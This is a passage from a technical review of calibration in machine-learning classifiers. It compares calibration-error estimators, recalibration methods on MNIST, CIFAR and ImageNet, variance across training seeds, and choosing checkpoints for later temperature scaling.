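| CIFAR-10, ECE by class | 0.030 | 0.021 | 30% |
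| ImageNet, ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 78% |
| ImageNet, ECE by class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 19% |

Nixon and colleagues conclude that ECE exaggerates the benefit of histogram binning. That seems right for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. ImageNet has only 50 labelled validation images per class, and the bins divide them further. With ten images in a bin and a confidence of 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of 0.10 from sampling noise, so much of the remaining 0.181 could be noise that no correction would remove.

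Roelofs and colleagues tested whether ECE leads to the right choice of recalibration method. They compared histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling on the outputs of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. To estimate the true calibration error, they fitted smooth curves to each network's confidence and accuracy. The method with the lowest standard ECE was also the best by this estimate for only three of the ten networks. Their own measure, ECE-sweep, picked the best method for seven. It gives every bin the same number of images and adds bins as long as accuracy never decreases from one bin to the next.

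Those smooth curves were increasing, so the comparison relies on the same assumption as ECE-sweep. They also found that bins with equal numbers of images had less bias than bins of equal width for every binned measure they tried, and this finding depends less on that assumption. Nixon and colleagues likewise found that rankings changed less with the number of bins when the bins held equal numbers of predictions.

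### Replacing the bins with a fitted curve

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, show that computing ECE amounts to fitting a correction to the test set. The correction is one line per bin, each parallel to the diagonal of the reliability diagram and placed to minimise squared error. ECE is then the average distance between the lines and the diagonal. One can therefore choose the number of bins by cross-validation, like any other setting of a fitted model, or replace the lines with isotonic regression, beta calibration or another curve.

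To compare these options, they needed a dataset large enough to reveal the true error, so they used CIFAR-5m, five million synthetic images on which networks perform much as they do on CIFAR-10. They estimated the true accuracy at each confidence from a million of these images, then applied each estimator to recalibrated networks using only 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 images. A continuous curve made of straight segments came closest to the true curve, with an average error of 0.0063, compared with 0.0095 for 15 bins with equal numbers of images.

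However, the best estimator depended on its purpose. For top-class confidence, beta calibration estimated calibration error most accurately, off by 0.0044 on average. Isotonic regression was off by 0.0072 but ranked six recalibration methods most accurately. Even its rankings had a correlation of only 0.66 with the true order, so ranking methods by estimated calibration error can easily put them in the wrong order.

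Other estimators use kernels, which average the outcomes of similar predictions without fixed bin boundaries. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) applies this idea to the entire probability vector. Smooth ECE (2024) applies it to two-class problems and sets the amount of smoothing automatically. But smoothing does not guarantee accuracy. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, an earlier kernel method had the least bias of all the estimators on perfectly calibrated models but the most on realistic ones.

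Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid testing a curve on the same labels that shaped it. They split the test set into five parts, fit a correction on four and evaluate it on the fifth, rotating until each part has served once. With two classes, the estimate is the average of

$$s_i\,(y_i - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability, $y_i$ is the 0-or-1 label, and $s_i$ is 1 if the correction raises the probability and −1 if it lowers it. Suppose the model says 0.9 for a group of inputs with a true rate of 0.8. A correction to 0.85 and one to 0.60 both point downwards, so both give the right answer, 0.1, on average. A correction to 0.95 would contribute −0.1. Mistakes in the fitted correction can therefore only lower the expected estimate, so on average V-ECE never exceeds the true error.

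V-ECE was tested on the outputs of 344 tabular classifiers, with new labels drawn from known probabilities. On two-class problems, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same points overestimated the average absolute gap in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for versions of V-ECE. On problems with more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators tested, while the 2022 kernel method overestimated the gap in 99% of trials.

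V-ECE still underestimated the error in multiclass problems, where its typical estimate was about 72% of the true absolute error and only 30% of the true squared error. In two-class problems, ordinary ECE with 15 equally full bins was statistically tied with the default version of V-ECE on the absolute error. Estimators fitted on the evaluation points were also better at ranking two-class models by that error. Equally full bins therefore remain a reasonable choice for two-class problems, and probably for top-class confidence, which is also a yes-or-no problem.

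### What "averaged over ten seeds" can mean

A better estimator does not show how much a result would vary if someone repeated the experiment. A repeat could use a new data split, retrain the network or refit the correction, and each of these measures a different source of variation.

**Redrawing the calibration and test images** shows how well a result holds for one particular network. In the simple network that gives every image logits of 4, 2 and 0, the best temperature is 1.16. Redrawing 5,000 calibration images would typically change that temperature by 0.018 and the confidence by 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the confidence would change by 1 point. Results also depend on the test images. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a 95% interval of 4.3% to 6.0% for the root mean square error of a CIFAR network after temperature scaling.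 The interval before scaling was 19.6% to 21.1%, so the improvement is clear, but a rival method with an error of 4.8% would not be clearly better.

**A new training seed** changes the network's starting weights and the order of the images, and therefore the logits, so it tests how well the result holds for the training recipe. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) reports validation accuracies of 94.7% to 95.2% and fitted temperatures of 1.33 to 1.39 for the ResNet-18s it trained on CIFAR-10. Each network thus needs its own temperature, even with the same recipe.

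Refitting the correction on the same data can change the results only if the fitting involves chance. Temperature scaling has a single best solution, so refitting it gives the same result. A correction that is itself a small neural network may end up with different weights each time.

Published averages do not always cover the same source of variation. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) averages all its results over ten seeds, but its ImageNet network was already trained, so the seeds there can only have changed the data split or the correction. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) uses five seeds. Both papers test ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the first computes ECE with 10 bins and the second with 15. The extra bins alone raise the noise floor by about 22% if the bins are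 equally full.

The choice of settings can change results as much as the seed does. In the first of these papers, using the two largest logits would have lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 1.89% to 1.23%. The second chooses the size of its correction network by the lowest mean ECE over five seeds on the calibration set. The lowest of many noisy values tends to be low partly by luck, so only a separate test set can show how good the chosen size is.

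Log-loss on CIFAR-10 gives a sense of scale. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports these results for a ResNet-56.

| Correction | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.254 ± 0.006 | 0.04 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.193 ± 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Platt scaling | 0.194 ± 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.202 ± 0.007 | 0.02 |

The spread in ECE rounds to zero in all four rows. Temperature scaling lowers log-loss by 0.061, about ten times the larger of the two spreads, so the gain is clear whichever source of variation the spreads describe. The 0.001 difference between temperature and Platt scaling is a quarter of either method's spread. The same caution applies to the spreads that Wenger and colleagues report for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

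### Lucky seeds and calibrated ensembles

The training seed alone can change test accuracy by half a percentage point. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies of 90.5% and 91.0% were about equally common. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so a half-point difference in accuracy also changes ECE by half a point unless mean confidence changes too.

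Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, asked whether the training runs that score highest on a test set really produce better networks. He trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. He split the test set in half and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that accuracy on unlimited new images would vary between runs by 0.033 points.

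The runs differ mainly in which difficult images they happen to get right. In one test, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did.

Jordan traces this variation to a calibration property of the whole collection of networks. Individual networks may be overconfident, but their votes are roughly calibrated: of the images that 30–40% of the networks call a cat, about 30–40% really are cats. With two classes, this determines how much accuracy varies. Suppose a share $q$ of the networks choose class 1 for some image. Calibrated votes mean that class 1 is correct with probability $q$, so the expected error rate is

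$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

Whichever class is correct, the variance of a single network's result on this image is $q(1-q)$, exactly half the expected error rate. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy over $n$ test images is therefore

$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}.$$

For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. The formula behind this figure predicted the variation almost perfectly across 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. With more classes, the theory gives only a lower limit on the variation.

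There are two exceptions. After only four epochs of training, most of the variation between runs reflected real differences in quality. There were also real differences between runs on images unlike the training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings, Jordan estimated a true standard deviation of 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on ordinary ImageNet images. In such cases, a single trained network is weaker evidence of how well the training recipe works.

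### Comparing corrections on the same networks

Two corrections can share the same trained network, calibration set and test images. The seed then affects both results in much the same way, and most of its effect disappears when one subtracts one result from the other. If the standard deviations are $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

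Suppose five training runs give the following log-losses.

| Run | Correction A | Correction B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.002 |
| Mean | 0.193 | 0.191 | 0.002 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0041 | 0.0039 | 0.0007 |

Treating the two columns as unrelated gives a 95% interval of 0.002 ± 0.006 for the difference, so either correction could be better. The paired differences give 0.002 ± 0.001, which clearly favours B. Readers cannot reach this conclusion from a table that reports only 0.193 ± 0.004 and 0.191 ± 0.004. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues likewise compare losses before and after correction on the same test examples.

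The number of runs needed depends on the effect one hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

$$7.85\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the example, detecting a difference of 0.0005 takes about 16 runs. Without pairing, each correction needs twice the number given by the formula, with $s$ now the spread of its own results. At a spread of 0.004, that comes to about 1,000 runs each. The formula is slightly optimistic when it gives very small numbers, because a few runs also give a poor estimate of $s$.

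This shortcut doesn't work for comparing training methods, because each method produces its own networks. With Jordan's standard deviation of 0.149 points, detecting a difference in accuracy of 0.3 points takes about four runs per method, and a difference of 0.1 points takes about 35. The gap in test error between log-loss and focal loss on CIFAR-10, 5.0% versus 5.3%, is therefore large enough to detect with a few runs of each, but too small to establish with one.

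More runs cannot make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same images. At the accuracy in Jordan's experiment, choosing 10,000 different test images would change the average over all runs by about 0.17 points. Repeated random splits of the same 10,000 images also reuse images, so ten splits provide less evidence than ten separate test sets, and an interval that treats the splits as independent is too narrow.

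Pairing also does not remove bias that differs between corrections. If one correction outputs ten distinct probabilities and another outputs thousands, binning may hide more of the second one's error in every run. More runs would then make the wrong ranking look more certain. Comparing corrections by log-loss or Brier score avoids this problem because neither score uses bins.

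## What happened when networks and trees were recalibrated on MNIST and CIFAR-100?

Wenger and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that recalibrate both tree ensembles and neural networks on the same kinds of images. They compared their Gaussian process method with temperature scaling and four one-versus-rest methods (Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration and Bayesian binning). They trained four tree ensembles and a small neural network for MNIST, and downloaded pretrained networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

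Each correction was fitted on only 1,000 calibration images. The test sets had 9,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and the results are averages over ten random splits. Wenger and colleagues computed expected calibration error (ECE) with 100 bins instead of the usual 15, because accurate networks put most of their predictions in one or two of 15 bins, where overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Using more bins also increases the ECE that comes from sampling noise, so these values are not directly comparable with those from papers that use 15.

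### Tree ensembles on MNIST

The four ensembles were AdaBoost, XGBoost, a random forest and a Mondrian forest, which can keep learning as new examples arrive. The table gives ECE in per cent.

| Model | None | Platt | Isotonic | Beta | Bayesian binning | Temperature | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 61.2 | 22.7 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 4.1 |
| XGBoost | 7.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
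| Mondrian forest | 21.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Random forest | 11.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Small network | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The tree ensembles were mainly underconfident. Wenger and colleagues report this for the boosting methods, and the forests' accuracies imply it for the forests. The random forest was right 94.5% of the time, so overconfidence can explain at most 5.5 points of its 11.8% ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

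AdaBoost was the most extreme case, with an accuracy of 73% but an average confidence of probably about 12%, barely above the 10% of a uniform guess over ten classes. This is the same squeezing of votes described earlier, but with ten classes. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 15.7%, because a single temperature on raw probabilities treats a given difference between two class probabilities the same way, however high or low they are. The Gaussian process, which can fit a nonlinear curve, reduced the ECE to 4.1%.

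XGBoost was far less underconfident before recalibration, and isotonic regression, beta calibration and the Gaussian process performed almost equally well on it. Their averages differed by less than 0.1 points, while each method varied by 0.14 to 0.18 points between splits.

Temperature scaling gave the random forest an ECE of 1.2%, the lowest in the table, even though Wenger and colleagues applied it to the forest's raw probabilities, which shifts some probability to classes that no tree chose. Top-class ECE ignores those classes. Log-loss would show whether the shift did harm, but Wenger and colleagues only plot it for one small network during training.

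### What the corrections did to accuracy

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for the same models.

| Model | None | Platt | Isotonic | Beta | Bayesian binning | Temperature | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 73.1 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 72.9 |
| XGBoost | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Mondrian forest | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 74.8 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
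| Random forest | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 0.04 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Small network | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 95.2 |

For XGBoost and the two forests, every method except Bayesian binning changed accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. For AdaBoost, all four one-versus-rest methods lowered accuracy substantially. Platt scaling cut AdaBoost's ECE by nearly two-thirds but lowered its accuracy from 73.1% to 66.0%. AdaBoost gives all ten classes similar probabilities, so small differences between the classes' separate calibration curves are probably enough to change how the classes rank.

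Bayesian binning left the random forest with an accuracy of 0.04%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Wenger and colleagues prove that ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The forest's ECE was 12.3%, so its average confidence was at most about 12.4%. The recalibrated probabilities were therefore nearly equal across classes, yet the true class almost never had the highest one. A software fault seems the most likely explanation.

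The Gaussian process lowered the small network's accuracy by 1.1 points and its ECE by only 0.2. Either the fitted curve decreased somewhere, or averaging the method's random draws changed some close predictions.

### Did each split use a newly trained model?

Wenger and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the MNIST models for each of the ten splits. The spread in accuracy suggests that they did not. If one fixed network classifies 96.25% of the 10,000 official test images correctly, its accuracy on a random 9,000 of them has a standard deviation of

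$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9625 \times 0.0375}{9{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10}} \approx 0.0006,$$

or 0.06 percentage points. The factor of 1/10 is there because any two such draws share most of their images. The reported spread for the small network is 0.07 points. By Jordan's formula, retraining would have contributed at least 0.14 points by itself.

Wenger and colleagues probably trained each model once, and their spreads reflect only the choice of calibration and test images. This is certain for the downloaded networks. A retrained random forest or small network might respond somewhat differently to the same corrections.

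### Two classes are easier

Wenger and colleagues also trained the five types of model on two-class problems from KITTI, which contains street-scene objects recorded as three-dimensional points, and PCam, which contains greyscale images of lymph node tissue, some of it cancerous. Each correction again used 1,000 calibration examples. The table gives ECE in per cent for four of the models.

| Data and model | None | Isotonic | Temperature | Gaussian process |
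|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, AdaBoost | 43.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| KITTI, XGBoost | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| KITTI, random forest | 7.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| KITTI, small network | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| PCam, AdaBoost | 25.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| PCam, XGBoost | 6.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| PCam, random forest | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| PCam, small network | 20.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

All three methods corrected AdaBoost's miscalibration here. Isotonic regression, which needs only one curve when there are two classes, had the lowest ECE of the three in six of the eight rows. For two-class problems, Wenger and colleagues recommend a simple method and do not claim that their own is better.

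On PCam, isotonic regression also raised the small network's accuracy from 59.3% to 65.0%. The network's scores were so far off that 0.5 was the wrong cut-off between the classes, and isotonic regression in effect moved it. Platt scaling raised accuracy to 62.4%. Temperature scaling cannot move the cut-off, so it left accuracy at 59.3%. The Gaussian process lowered accuracy to 57.8%. Recalibration can therefore improve accuracy when a model's probabilities are skewed toward one class.

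A further experiment on KITTI, this time with more than two classes, tested the effect of setting calibration data aside. Two Mondrian forests received the examples in random order and requested a label only when a prediction was uncertain enough. After the first 500 examples, one forest reserved 250 for calibration at regular intervals. It was less accurate at first because it had less training data. By the end of the dataset, it was about as accurate as the other forest and had used about 10% fewer labels, because its recalibrated confidence led to fewer unnecessary requests.

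### One hundred classes

Four of the five CIFAR-100 networks were 82–83% accurate and had ECEs of 5–7% before any correction. These are the results for two of them, in per cent.

| Correction | WideResNet, ECE | WideResNet, accuracy | DenseNet, ECE | DenseNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 81.83 | 7.17 | 82.74 |
| Platt | 8.38 | 81.05 | 8.01 | 82.18 |
| Isotonic | 6.61 | 80.48 | 6.65 | 81.55 |
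| Beta | 5.39 | 80.84 | 5.43 | 81.89 |
| Bayesian binning | 3.84 | 78.22 | 3.76 | 79.38 |
| Temperature | 4.44 | 81.83 | 3.77 | 82.74 |
| Gaussian process | 2.83 | 81.81 | 2.37 | 82.75 |

Isotonic regression, with about ten calibration images per class, lowered accuracy by more than a point on both networks and barely changed ECE. Bayesian binning cut ECE by more than 40% and matched temperature scaling's ECE on DenseNet, but it lowered accuracy by more than three points, which ECE alone doesn't show.

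The Gaussian process had the lowest ECE on both networks and left accuracy almost unchanged. Its ECEs are close to what sampling noise alone would produce with 100 bins, so they may reflect little real calibration error in the top class. On AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network with an initial ECE of 27.5%, the Gaussian process tied with temperature scaling at about 3.7%.

### One calibration image per class

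ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 1,000 calibration images provide one per class on average. This is what happened to a ResNet-50.

| Correction | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 76.1% |
| Platt | 8.8% | 47.1% |
| Isotonic | 27.2% | 48.1% |
| Beta | 22.5% | 47.9% |
| Bayesian binning | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Temperature | 3.4% | 76.1% |
| Gaussian process | 3.4% | 76.1% |

The size of the drop is predictable. A random sample of 1,000 images has no examples of about 36.8% of the classes, so the network can no longer predict those classes after isotonic regression. If accuracy on the remaining classes stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 0.632 × 76.1% = 48.1%, which matches the reported figure. Multiplying the original accuracy by 0.632 also predicts accuracy after isotonic regression to within 0.4 points for 12 of the 13 ImageNet networks. AlexNet's accuracy was about a point lower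 than predicted.

So nearly all the lost accuracy comes from classes missing from the calibration set. Platt scaling and beta calibration probably fail for the same reason, because a curve fitted only to negative examples also stays near zero.

Temperature scaling and the Gaussian process avoid the problem by applying the same correction to all classes. Across the 13 networks, ECE was 3.2–5.2% after temperature scaling and 2.5–3.7% after the Gaussian process. Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of two networks, including InceptionV4, whose ECE rose from 3.2% to 4.6%. The Gaussian process had the lower ECE on nine networks, and its advantage was largest on NASNet-A-Large, where its ECE was 2.6%, compared with 5.2% for temperature scaling.

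Small differences between the two methods are not reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, the Gaussian process was slightly better on DenseNet-121 and slightly worse on ResNet-152. In the final version, both results are reversed. Changes to the method between the versions may have contributed.

### What happened to log-loss on CIFAR-100

Guo and colleagues tabulated log-loss, ECE and test error for five CIFAR-100 networks. They used 5,000 calibration images and 15 bins. The table gives averages over the five networks.

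| Correction | ECE | Test error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 30.4% | 1.33 |
| Histogram binning | 3.5% | 38.3% | 1.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.4% | 31.0% | 1.27 |
| Bayesian binning | 4.4% | 31.2% | 1.47 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.5% | 30.4% | 1.10 |
| Vector scaling | 1.6% | 30.6% | 1.11 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | 21.0% | 40.0% | 2.21 |

Histogram binning and Bayesian binning cut average ECE by more than 60% but increased both error and log-loss. Histogram binning raised the error by eight points, possibly because its bins were too large. If the 15 bins held equal numbers of images, the top bin for each class would contain 333 images, although only about 50 calibration images belong to that class. Every image in that bin gets the same score for the class, so several classes can end up nearly tied for the same image.

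The averages hide a difference between networks in how isotonic regression affected log-loss.

| Network | ECE, none | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature | Log-loss, none | Log-loss, isotonic | Log-loss, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 16.5% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 1.498 | 1.207 | 1.044 |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 12.7% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.116 | 1.032 | 0.861 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 1.343 | 1.209 | 1.057 |
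| DenseNet-40 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 1.013 | 1.062 | 0.903 |
| LeNet-5 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.664 | 1.817 | 1.656 |

Isotonic regression lowered ECE on all five networks, but it raised log-loss on DenseNet and LeNet, the two that were best calibrated at the start. The other three had more calibration error to remove, and removing it lowered log-loss by more than merged scores and overfitting raised it. Temperature scaling lowered log-loss on every network, by 0.45 for the ResNet-110 but only 0.008 for LeNet.

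The flexible methods did better on datasets with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, histogram binning raised a ResNet-110's error by only about 0.2 points, and matrix scaling gave it a log-loss of 0.205, slightly below the 0.210 from temperature scaling. But low ECE was still a poor guide to log-loss. On the SVHN house numbers, histogram binning cut ECE from 0.44% to 0.14%, the lowest of any method, but raised log-loss from 0.084 to 0.114.

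### How many images each class needs

Results for isotonic regression from several experiments can be ordered by the average number of calibration images per class.

| Dataset and network | Experiment | Images per class | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Wenger and colleagues | 1 | 78.3%, 49.3% | 5.5%, 27.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Wenger and colleagues | 10 | 81.8%, 80.5% | 6.6%, 6.6% |
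| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | Chidambaram and Ge | 20 | 70.2%, 68.7% | 13.3%, 6.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Guo and colleagues | 25 | 77.7%, 77.1% | 5.5%, 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Guo and colleagues | 50 | 72.0%, 71.4% | 15.0%, 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Guo and colleagues | 500 | 93.0%, 93.0% | 4.5%, 1.1% |

The networks and the number of bins differ between experiments, so only the broad pattern is informative. The best comparison is between the two ResNet-152 rows, where isotonic regression lowered accuracy by 29 points with one image per class and by 0.6 points with 25.

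Log-loss takes more data to recover than accuracy does. In the ResNet-152 experiment with 25 images per class, log-loss still rose from 0.90 to 1.19. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-100, it fell for three networks and rose for two. With 500 images per class on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.33 to 0.24 for the Wide ResNet.

Even with 25 images per class for calibration, Bayesian binning raised the test error of a DenseNet-161 on ImageNet from 22.6% to 47.6%, while lowering its ECE from 6.3% to 3.5%.

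### Later results

With the penalties described earlier, Kull and colleagues got much better results from flexible corrections. Dirichlet calibration brought their ResNet-110 for CIFAR-100 to a log-loss of 1.10, while temperature scaling had brought the 2017 network to 1.04. Correction reduced the gap in log-loss between the two networks from 0.19 to 0.06, so most of the original gap was miscalibration. The remaining gap doesn't show which correction is better, because the networks are different.

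Kull and colleagues also used a statistical test to look for errors that remain after temperature scaling. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, they drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the network's own probabilities, so the network was perfectly calibrated for those labels. Top-class ECE was higher than with the real labels in 170 sets, giving a p-value of 0.017. When they measured each class separately, the p-value was below 0.0001, clear evidence of remaining error. Dirichlet calibration raised that p-value to 0.016 but lowered the class-by-class ECE by only about 3%.

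More recent work on CIFAR-100 has improved only modestly on temperature scaling. In the 2025 results above from Arad and Rosset and from Berta and colleagues, the best new method beat temperature scaling by less than 0.1 in log-loss on every network except the old LeNet.

Matrix scaling without a penalty raised log-loss by 0.5 to 1.2 in the 2017 experiments, and it did far more damage in those of Berta and colleagues. The fitting procedures probably differed in how far they ran. Stopping an optimiser early limits how extreme the fitted weights become, so it acts as an unintended penalty.

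ECEs have not fallen much since 2017 either. In the 2017 study, temperature scaling brought the ECEs of the five networks down to between 1.0% and 2.3%. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) reports 1.89%, which is within that range even though it was computed with fewer bins.

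## Should training stop earlier if the model will be recalibrated?

Early stopping means keeping the version of a model, or checkpoint, that did best on held-out validation data and discarding any later training. Most users keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation log-loss. In an overconfident network, log-loss often reaches its minimum while accuracy is still improving. If the user will recalibrate anyway, the evidence mostly favours a later checkpoint.

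### A small network on MNIST

Wenger and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and measured its test error, log-loss and expected calibration error (ECE) after every epoch. Test error kept falling, but ECE began to rise after 20 epochs, and log-loss eventually rose too. Stopping at epoch 20 would have kept ECE low but given up the later gains in accuracy. Instead, they applied their Gaussian process method after training finished, which improved the probabilities and maintained accuracy.

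They plot these results without giving numbers. In the earlier results for a small MNIST network, possibly a different one, Platt scaling roughly halved ECE and barely changed accuracy, while the Gaussian process did less well.

The example does not show how good the network from epoch 20 would have been after recalibration. This matters because a user who recalibrates will never use the raw probabilities of either checkpoint.

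### Refine, then calibrate

Suppose a two-class network has the same confidence on every image, and training raises its confidence faster than its accuracy.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-loss | Log-loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 85% | 0.85 | 0.423 | 0.423 |
| Later | 88% | 0.97 | 0.448 | 0.367 |

The earlier checkpoint has the lower log-loss, so ordinary early stopping would keep it. But a temperature of 1.74 reduces the later checkpoint's confidence to 0.88, and its log-loss is then much lower. Recalibration can remove calibration error, but only training can reduce refinement error, the part of the loss that remains after a perfect correction.

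Berta and colleagues turn this into a procedure in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, which they call "refine, then calibrate":

1. After each epoch, run the network on the validation set and fit a temperature to its logits.
2. Record the validation log-loss at that temperature.
3. After training, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded value, together with its temperature.

The loss remaining after the best possible correction is the refinement error, but an unrestricted correction fitted to a finite validation set would memorise the labels. A single temperature is unlikely to overfit much, although it leaves any miscalibration that one number cannot fix. Fitting it is quick and needs no retraining.

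The procedure fits and scores each temperature on the same images, which could cause overfitting. On tabular data, Berta and colleagues also tried a five-fold version that scored each temperature on examples not used to fit it, and the two versions worked equally well.

### Why the two errors reach their minima at different times

The theory uses the linear model and two normally distributed classes described earlier. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the features within each class, $w$ the model's weights and $w_\star$ the ideal ones. Two numbers then determine both errors:

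$$a = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w_\star}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}, \qquad c = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}.$$

Berta and colleagues call $a$ the expertise level and $c$ the confidence level. The error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Refinement error also depends only on $a$. Doubling all the weights doubles $c$ but leaves $a$ unchanged. The model is calibrated when $c = a$. If $a = 2$ and $c = 3$, for example, the error rate is 16% and a temperature of $3/2 = 1.5$ removes all the calibration error. But $c$ need not equal $a$ at the point in training where $a$ is highest.

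To show that the two can differ, they analysed logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where weakening the penalty acts like training for longer. In an example with half as many features as examples and a best possible error rate of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the final log-loss by 2%. In the most favourable cases, the reduction reached 25%.

Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. Calibration error reaches its minimum first when most features are about equally informative, and Berta and colleagues see the same pattern in image networks. Refinement error can reach its minimum first when there are a few useful features among many poor ones. In that case, the best checkpoint to recalibrate may come before the one with the lowest log-loss, so planning to recalibrate is not a reason to train for as long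 as possible.

### Results on image networks

Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each run lasted 300 epochs and used 10% of the training images for validation. They chose one checkpoint by validation log-loss and another by validation log-loss after temperature scaling, then applied temperature scaling to both. The table gives average test results.

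| Network and dataset | Log-loss, chosen by raw loss | Log-loss, chosen by scaled loss | Accuracy, chosen by raw loss | Accuracy, chosen by scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
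| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered log-loss by about 3% for both networks, well outside the 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.008. Accuracy barely changed, and ECE after scaling fell from about 2% to 1.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points. On SVHN, the rule had almost no effect.

These gains are small compared with those from recalibration itself. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered average log-loss by 0.23, while choosing a better checkpoint here lowered it by about 0.03. The gain from checkpoint choice also depends on the learning-rate schedule and regularization strength.

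Choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy is simpler but less reliable. On CIFAR-100 it gave log-losses of 1.001 and 0.791, better than the usual rule but worse than the new rule. For the ResNet-18 on SVHN it gave 0.124, the worst of the three rules.

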